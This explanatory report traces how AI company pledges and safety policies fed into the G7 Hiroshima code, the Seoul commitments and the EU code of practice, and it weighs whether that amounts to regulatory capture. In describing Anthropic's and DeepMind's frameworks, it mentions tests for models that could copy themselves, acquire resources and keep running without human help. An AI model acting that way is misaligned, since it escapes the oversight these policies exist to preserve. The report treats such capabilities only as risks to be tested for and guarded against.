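# How AI companies shaped the G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice

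## What are these texts, and what counts as writing them?

The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice set out how developers of the most capable AI models should manage risk. Governments or EU institutions issued all three between October 2023 and July 2025, but much of the content came from AI companies' own pledges and safety policies, and the companies helped in different ways to turn it into official text.

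The G7 code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on AI governance that Japan led within the G7. G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the finished code on 30 October 2023 and called on AI developers to commit to it. The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea hosted an AI safety summit and announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The EU code was drawn up under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

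| | G7 code of conduct | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 October 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 10 July 2025 |
| Issued by | G7 leaders | UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | European Commission, from a text by independent experts |
| Addressed to | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems | Companies developing frontier AI | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
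| Legal force | None; voluntary guidance | None; voluntary commitments | Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law |
| Who could sign | Organisations from business, academia, civil society or the public sector could endorse it | AI companies: 16 at first, 20 by February 2025 | Any provider of a general-purpose model, for the whole code or a single chapter |

### The basic terms

Despite their similar names, a code of conduct and a code of practice are quite different in law. The G7's code of conduct is a list of recommended actions, and a developer that ignores it breaks no law. In *Documents of Achievement*, the official collection of Hiroshima AI Process texts, the governments describe the code as "voluntary guidance" for use while they work out more lasting rules.

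Companies can sign and follow the EU's code of practice to show that they meet legal duties they have whether or not they sign. Those duties fall on model providers, the EU term for companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the market. All providers must disclose some information about their models and have a copyright policy. A small number have further duties because their models carry what the AI Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Providers that don't sign must prove compliance another way. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must do this for its transparency and copyright duties.

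The Seoul text consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges companies to make or keep. Governments usually announce such promises, which makes them seem official. They may matter more than their legal status suggests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six arrangements for governing AI, classes the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories as self-governance, yet calls them the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. That claim is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act applies to many of the same models.

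A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level of the day. The Seoul text defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company can drop out of the category because its rivals have improved. AGORA's archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

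The central promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities a company would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

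A safety framework is built around risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company tests the model before release, and during training if it sees fit, to check how close it is to the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards and judges whether they bring the risk back below it. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that cannot get the risk below the threshold must, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

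### Three ways for a company to write an official text

A signatory is a company that has formally agreed to a text, but signing is not evidence that the company helped write it. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul list in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), almost nine months after the text appeared. They were rule-takers, meaning companies expected to follow a text they had no real part in writing. A company counts as an author only if its choices affected the wording, which can happen in at least three ways.

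A company can help write a text without attending any meeting about it, because its earlier practice can supply the content. In July 2023 seven American companies made a set of pledges at the White House, including one to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", in the summary by the law firm Allen & Overy (2023). The G7 code of that October contains a clause on detecting insider threats, for example by limiting access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" (the weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model). The Seoul text also pairs insider threats with the same phrase about weights. The transfer was deliberate, since within days of the pledges the American secretaries of state and commerce, Antony Blinken and Gina Raimondo, wrote in an article on the US Department of Commerce website that they would work through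 the G7's Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise" them.

Companies can also take part in the drafting. The best public sign of this at Seoul is a remark by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, in the UK government press release that announced the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Lee welcomed them as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two host countries, which presents the companies as the main authors. The British wording in the same release is that the two governments "have secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests that the companies agreed to something the governments wanted. Both statements are publicity, and they don't establish who proposed which clause.

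The remaining way for companies to influence a text is to withhold their signatures. A voluntary text embarrasses its issuer if the main companies refuse to sign it, so a company can win changes before it decides whether to sign. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, came close to describing such a bargain when the EU code appeared. "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code," he said, as reported by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article for a privacy professionals' association. He and four colleagues also alleged that the Commission had allowed late removals of provisions on public transparency, and that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. Benifei was a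 party to the dispute. An industry association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, complained at the same time that the final code was still too prescriptive, so the concessions, whatever their size, had not given the industry everything it wanted.

The routes can overlap. A company's own policy may become the model for a clause, and the company may then comment on the draft clause and withhold its signature until the wording suits it.

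### The evidence for authorship

Most of the drafting papers for the G7 and Seoul texts are unpublished. The Hiroshima Process's official collection contains only finished documents. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the Seoul text, contains the commitments and a log with two entries, one for the first publication and one for the later addition of companies. Anyone who wants to know who wrote these texts has to infer it from official statements and matching content.

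Matching wording is good evidence that one text drew on another. When an unusual phrase about model weights appears in a company pledge and then in two international documents, it is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the British press release describes the Seoul commitments as building on the American pledges and the Hiroshima code. But a match doesn't show who drafted the original. Officials may have pressed the companies for the wording of the first pledge, in which case the language that later appeared abroad came partly from the government. Shared ideas without shared wording are weaker evidence, because many people in a small field held the same ideas at the same time.

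Statements by the participants need similar care. In the Seoul press release Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". OpenAI was claiming to have set a precedent, which companies have reasons to do. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the standard modern treatment of the subject, discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the industry controlled its regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the industry to gain that control.

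The EU process is much better documented than the G7 and Seoul ones, through successive published drafts, leaked position papers and a public dispute over the last revisions. Readers can compare each change between drafts with what companies had asked for, but they usually have to infer why the drafters made it.

### Capture, standardisation and four tests

The usual charge against rules that an industry helped to write is capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as the result or process by which regulation consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that opponents could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry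 acted with intent and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that this standard may miss some real cases, but think mistaken claims of capture are far more common. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, notes that the industry's wishes and the public interest can coincide, so a rule that pleases the industry is not enough to show capture.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. It is weak when the industry has reduced the value of the rules but the public still gains from having them.

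Causation is the hardest part to prove. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be seen, because it is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without the lobbying. He adds that even the benefit to industry can be unclear. For example, firms that persuade a regulator to reduce their costs from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion have gained something, but they still have to pay the remaining billions.

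Research on AI policy makes the same distinction. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, none of them then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They define capture as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest. Influence alone is not capture, and some of it is useful because companies know things about their systems that officials do not. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy such as lobbying in 13. Most worried about weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that shut out competitors, and most thought American policy was not yet captured. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view and write of industry "interference" and government "complicity". The mechanisms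 they list include the argument that regulation stifles innovation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, examples of companies making that argument show that the companies acted, but the effect on policy still needs proof.

The concept of capture is easier to apply to the EU code than to the G7 and Seoul texts. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed. For the EU code, that statute is the AI Act. The G7 and Seoul texts have no underlying statute and are not regulation in the ordinary sense, so anyone claiming capture there has to rely on a contestable account of what the public needed, or on evidence that the promises took the place of law.

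The same events can be described more favourably as standardisation, which means turning scattered practices into one common reference against which everyone can be compared. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the Seoul commitments to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. An industry can weaken a text that still makes its members easier to compare, which would be both weak capture and useful standardisation.

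Four questions follow from these definitions, and they apply to all three texts.

1. Did the text move towards industry's position? An answer needs a starting point, such as an earlier draft or a law.
2. Did industry cause the move? Lobbying followed by the desired change is suggestive. The case is stronger if officials had resisted the change before, or if nobody else wanted it.
3. Did the text add obligations? The term for this is additionality: what a commitment requires beyond what its signatories already did or would have done anyway. If the answer is "nothing", a text may still be a handy reference, but it has not made anyone safer by changing what companies do.
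4. Can outsiders revise and enforce it? Wei and colleagues count enforcement and the design of institutions, as well as the wording of rules, among the places where policy can depart from the public interest. The Seoul companies may change their own approaches if they explain the change in public. The G7 governments promised reviews and proposals for monitoring tools. In the EU, signatories answer to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, for duties that are law.

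## How did an American pledge become the G7 code of conduct?

The Hiroshima AI Process began in May 2023, when G7 leaders agreed at their summit to develop policy together on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) traces what followed. The leaders had a finished code by 30 October, which is quick for seven governments and the EU. One likely reason is that they could start from the eight commitments by seven American AI companies that the White House had published on 21 July. Much of the G7 code repeats those commitments, in places word for word.

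### The White House commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) contains their promises, which were to:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do.
2. Share information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
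3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and visual content.
6. Publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of significant new models.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
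8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

Where these commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023. The commitment to mark AI-generated content excludes text, as well as audio and images that are obviously artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants. The companies intended all the commitments to lapse once regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

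The public record of the negotiations is thin and consists mostly of press reports about meetings. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss cybersecurity. She urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. In May the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris, according to *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. By July there was a deal, which *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described as "brokered" by the administration.

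An official pressed the companies on watermarking, the only commitment for which these reports show either side pressing the other. The government may have supplied other content too. Morrison Foerster links the commitments to the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Commerce Department had released in January 2023, and the commitment on information sharing names that framework as an example of a shared standard. FedScoop reported that a White House official told reporters some of the commitments would change the status quo for the companies, though the official had an interest in making the deal sound demanding.

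Other details look more like the companies' work. The watermarking commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants, an exemption that a firm selling a voice assistant has an obvious reason to want. The security commitment treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which the companies also wanted to protect for commercial reasons. But without drafts, nobody outside the talks can say which side proposed these passages.

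Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) noted that the pledge fell well short of several bills then before Congress, and that opponents of tougher laws could use it as a reason for delay. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR (2023) that established firms could "game" such an arrangement while newcomers had no say in it. The administration presented the pledge as a first step towards binding obligations and acknowledged that managing AI's risks would require new laws.

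### From Washington to the G7

The administration planned from the start to take the commitments abroad. It promised in the White House document to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". According to O'Brien and Miller, officials had consulted other countries about the commitments by the day of the announcement.

The following week the secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, named the Hiroshima Process as the forum. They added that the G7's work could inform a code of conduct "for private actors and governments". The eventual code was narrower, since all eleven of its actions are for organisations that develop AI. In the preamble, the G7 governments remind states of their human rights obligations and commit to propose ways of monitoring the code, but the code has no comparable list of actions for governments.

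G7 digital ministers issued a statement on 7 September that the leaders later cited as progress towards the code. Five days later, the White House announced that eight more companies had made the same commitments. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The G7 leaders welcomed the code on 30 October, 101 days after the original pledge.

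They published it alongside a set of guiding principles. On 1 December the ministers endorsed a larger package that also included plans for joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content, and a background report on generative AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation made up mostly of wealthy democracies. By then there were twelve guiding principles. Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain that the code turns eleven of them into more detailed instructions for developers. The twelfth concerns the responsible use of AI.

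American officials later reported that the plan had worked. The US State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, published on 6 May 2024, states that the United States "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the Japanese-led process. The department was describing its own success, so its claim needs other support. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, gave a similar account when the code appeared. Its statement of support, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, said that the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July" and would make those commitments operate globally. The wording of the code is better evidence than either statement.

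### The two texts compared

Each of the eight commitments has a counterpart among the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

| White House commitment | G7 action | Main changes in the G7 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | Adds nuclear risks, threats to democracy and human rights, and testing at several stages |
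| 2. Information sharing | 4. Information sharing and incident reporting | Adds incident reports and sharing with the public; drops the American risk framework |
| 3. Security of unreleased weights | 6. Security controls | Adds algorithms, servers, datasets and physical security |
| 4. Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2. Find and mitigate problems after deployment | Adds monitoring for misuse; makes rewards an option to consider |
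| 5. Marking audio and visual content | 7. Content authentication | Covers AI-generated content in general, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 6. Public reports on models | 3. Public reports on systems | Adds risks to human rights; asks developers to keep reports up to date |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 8. Research on societal, safety and security risks | Adds democratic values, disinformation and environmental impacts |
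| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | 9. AI for the world's greatest challenges | Adds the UN development goals; drops cyber threats |
| No counterpart | 5. Governance and risk management policies | New |
| No separate counterpart | 10. International technical standards | Expands a passing mention of standards bodies |
| No separate counterpart | 11. Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | Mostly new; the pledge mentions privacy as a research topic |

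The two texts match most closely in their lists of dangers that developers should test for. The White House text tells companies to consider how AI might "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 text repeats this clause, with a few added words about non-state actors. Both texts then say that offensive cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include in a system". All five dangers on the White House list reappear in the G7 code, which adds two more: threats to democratic values and human rights, and the risk of a chain reaction that affects "an entire city" or community.

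The code's first action refers to "Organizations making these commitments", which is odd because the code consists of recommendations, and no company had yet agreed to it through the G7 when the leaders published it. The phrase is probably left over from the White House document, which uses "companies making this commitment" under each of its eight headings.

The additions came from several places, and the code identifies only some of them. It says it builds on the 2019 OECD AI Principles, and it refers companies to UN and OECD standards on responsible business. Unlike the White House pledge, it also tells organisations not to develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights.

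Some of the new vocabulary suggests European influence. The code refers several times to a system's "placement on the market", a standard term in EU product law that the White House text does not use, and it singles out "systemic risks". The EU was negotiating the AI Act during the same months. The code's last action covers personal data and copyright, which were concerns in Europe but also elsewhere. This evidence is much weaker than the word-for-word evidence for the American text's influence.

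Japan's contribution is harder to find in the wording. Japan chaired the talks and chose the subject for its presidency, but it did not publish its AI Guidelines for Business until April 2024, so the finished guidelines cannot have been a source for the code.

The effect of public consultation is equally unclear. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders promised consultations to keep the code up to date and told ministers to seek views from academia, civil society and business, including in developing countries. Those promises cover the period after publication, and neither the statement nor the code lists anyone the governments consulted beforehand.

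### How much of this was company influence?

The matching passages leave little doubt that the drafters used the American text as a base for most of the code. The resemblance would mean little if the G7 members' policies already agreed, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa say the code aligns closely with existing policies across all the members. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of their study from a Washington think tank, likewise finds "significant overlap" between the code and the members' own rules. But the two researchers compare themes found in nearly every AI policy of the period, such as transparency and risk management, and shared themes cannot explain why the code has whole clauses in common with a single document.

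It is much less certain that those clauses began with the companies, since officials may have supplied some of them and others may have come from the Commerce Department's framework. For example, a White House official was urging companies to adopt watermarking three months before they promised anything, so comparing only the two texts could mislead a reader into thinking that the G7's policy on it began as a company promise.

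The G7's changes do not settle whether the companies controlled the drafting either. The governments dropped exemptions that suited the companies, for models already on the market and for text and the voices of assistants. Companies in control of the drafting would presumably have kept these. But the exemptions mattered less in a document that bound nobody, and the G7 also weakened some of the language. The seven companies had committed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws, or to extend their existing schemes to AI, whereas the code only encourages organisations to consider such measures.

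The action on data and intellectual property is even weaker. It encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyright-protected content. The companies' pledge didn't mention copyright, a commercially awkward subject for firms that train models on other people's work. The mild wording could be due to industry pressure or to disagreement among governments with different copyright laws.

The companies' most definite influence on the code was that the pledge needed their agreement. Any promise they refused in July would have been missing from the pledge, so other governments would have had to propose it for the code themselves. Outside oversight may be an example. O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the pledge called for it without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The G7 code also calls for "independent external testing" without naming the testers. It is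 unknown whether the companies resisted anything firmer in July.

### The OECD reporting framework

The code did include a promise to develop monitoring tools, and the companies' role in that work is documented. During Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way of tracking how organisations applied the code, which led to a questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the seventeen organisations on the task force that informed its development. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies, including Mistral AI, NEC, Google and, separately, Google DeepMind. The other three are a German AI research centre, the French national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Of the seven companies that made the original White House pledge, only Inflection is missing. The OECD says government, academia and civil society also gave input.

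The OECD piloted a draft of the reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that 20 organisations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that specialise in auditing or compliance. It does not name them. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and France and Italy had no participants. The OECD then looked for overlaps with other reporting schemes, to avoid asking companies for the same information twice, and launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

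Organisations answer questions based on the code's eleven actions, including how they assess risks, respond to incidents and share information. The OECD invites them to update their answers every year. The answers are largely narrative, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site. This lets a company explain an unusual practice properly, but makes it hard for readers to compare companies that emphasise different things.

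Nobody checks the answers before publication. The OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions and that the organisations alone are responsible for accuracy. Participants receive recognition under a Hiroshima Process brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. Journalists, researchers and competitors can still challenge the published reports, and a company that misdescribes its practices takes some risk, but the framework has no procedure for resolving a challenge.

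This also limits what the OECD can conclude from the reports. According to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the OECD's first analysis found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but that finding was based on the developers' own accounts.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen companies had committed to the first round of reporting by the launch, with a deadline of 15 April 2025. The first batch of published reports came from nineteen organisations. Amazon, one of the thirteen, did not publish its report until 31 October. The OECD's list now holds 60 reports, 25 dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, so about 44 separate organisations have taken part.

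Many of the newer participants are far from the frontier of AI development. In May 2026 the OECD released a second version of the framework, designed to attract small and medium-sized businesses and to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. The 2026 reports include one from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and one from a preparatory school in South Korea. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Meta, which was on the task force, is not named in the list for either year. The list also shows no 2026 report from Amazon or Mistral AI, although both had pledged to use the new version.

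## How did company safety policies become the Seoul commitments?

The White House pledge that supplied most of the G7 code takes up a single sentence of the Seoul commitments, in which the companies affirm all eight of its promises and now call them "current best practices". In the rest of the text, which AGORA reproduces, each company makes a promise that was not in the pledge, to publish a safety framework that sets out in advance what the company would do if one of its models became dangerous.

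Anthropic published a framework in September 2023. Less than six weeks later, British officials described the approach in general terms, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to adopt it.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

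Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which it based loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are not yet useful to someone planning an attack, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. Anthropic postponed defining Level 4 but promised to do so before it trained any Level 3 model.

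The policy begins by naming the dangerous capabilities. A model would reach Level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic measured the added danger of misuse against what people could already learn from search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of this baseline so that it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

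Anthropic promised to run the tests during training whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Testers had to look for the model's best performance, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can seem unable to carry them out even when it could. Anthropic also disregarded safety training when deciding a model's level, because a thief who stole the weights could almost certainly undo that training for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

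The tests need a threshold. For self-copying, Anthropic chose a 50 per cent success rate across a list of tasks. It had no comparable figure for biological weapons and planned to work out the details with biosecurity experts.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin. It aimed to set its tests so that a model would fail them while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the level at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test would face the next after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when it should still be below that level. But this margin depends on how good the tests are, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model could do.

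Each level has its own safeguards. Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic would need enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only if leading experts spent at least "many dozens of hours" on each type of threat and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

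If a model set off the alarm before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could resume training after writing a better test and updating the policy. If the model was close to Level 3, the company would keep training paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

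Anthropic controlled all these decisions. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it threatened global catastrophe. Outsiders could therefore compare the company's conduct with its published policy, but the policy gave them no power over that conduct.

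### The first OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model would rate medium if it helped experts create a known biological threat, high if it let someone with basic training do so, and critical if it let anyone do so. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and later reduced the four levels to two in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

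Each model was scored separately before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. By default, the chief executive or a person they chose made the decisions. An internal advisory group made recommendations, and the board could overrule those decisions.

OpenAI's rules for release and development depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas Anthropic's levels depended on what a model could do without safeguards. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because under either policy a company that trusted its safeguards could keep releasing more capable models.

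Google DeepMind announced its version on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of present-day models. The company set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. There were seven levels, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A model would reach the first autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The company planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further refinement.

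Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at Seoul. The framework was published too late to be an obvious source for the commitments, although the company could have drawn on its contents in any earlier talks.

These were the only detailed frameworks that any of the sixteen Seoul companies had published before the summit, according to METR.

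### The British government's nine processes

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Their replies appeared on 27 October. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's page of links to the policies also includes Inflection.

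The companies had to cover nine areas. On the same day, the government published its own guide to them, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). According to the guide, many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023. These six correspond to seven of the eight White House commitments, because officials combined information sharing with public reporting. Officials left out the eighth, a promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges, and suggested two further processes for preventing misuse of models and checking training data.

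The remaining process, which they put first, was "responsible capability scaling". Companies would assess risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each threshold and prepare to pause if the safeguards were missing. Anthropic's policy works the same way, but with numbered levels. Anthropic had also worried about "overshooting" a threshold and created a safety buffer to prevent it. The British guide uses the same word and recommends "buffer thresholds" to address the problem.

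Officials proposed a larger role for outsiders than Anthropic did. They wanted companies to consult governments and others when setting thresholds, and to tell the authorities when a model met a threshold and again before releasing it. They also recommended external checks that companies were following their policies. They wanted thresholds to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

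The government's guide promoted a new practice as well as recording existing ones. The government said it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and was "merely detailing the current suite available", but it also meant the guide to help readers understand "what good policy might look like". In its press release, the government said "several" companies were already putting capability scaling into action. At that point only Anthropic had published a detailed framework, although others may have been working on theirs in private.

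When Anthropic announced its policy, it said it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to Donelan's request, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the approach and called on all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Its stated reason was that companies would then compete to solve safety problems. It also had a commercial reason, because a company that has promised to pause is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have promised the same.

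The idea moved between a nonprofit, companies and governments. Anthropic credited the broader approach to ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, and also mentioned emerging policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Donelan made her request in the same month Anthropic published its policy, and it is unclear which came first. The British government's version then influenced Google DeepMind. The company's announcement, reproduced in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, describes the framework as following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", which was the British term.

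### What the companies promised at Seoul

The companies agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which France would host in early 2025. The commitments consist of eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. It takes up five of the eight paragraphs:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
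2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how the company chose them and give specific examples. The thresholds should be consistent with international agreements that the company's home government has joined.
3. Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights.
4. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold.
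5. Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of new science and international standards.

The fourth paragraph contains the strongest promise in the text, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's thresholds. The British government put this promise near the top of its press release. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise in the release but added that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary commitments.

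The promise is firm once a company has concluded that a model is too dangerous. But the company also sets the threshold, chooses how to test for it, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that wanted to release a risky model could make any of these decisions in its own favor without breaking the promise, though it would have to defend the decision if its reasoning became public.

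The commitments also do not require companies to give independent evaluators or their home governments access to models. Companies should consider results from both "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

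The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph. In it, companies commit to follow their own frameworks, keep their internal governance under review and assign people and resources to the work. This accountability is internal, since the paragraph names no outside body to which a company must answer.

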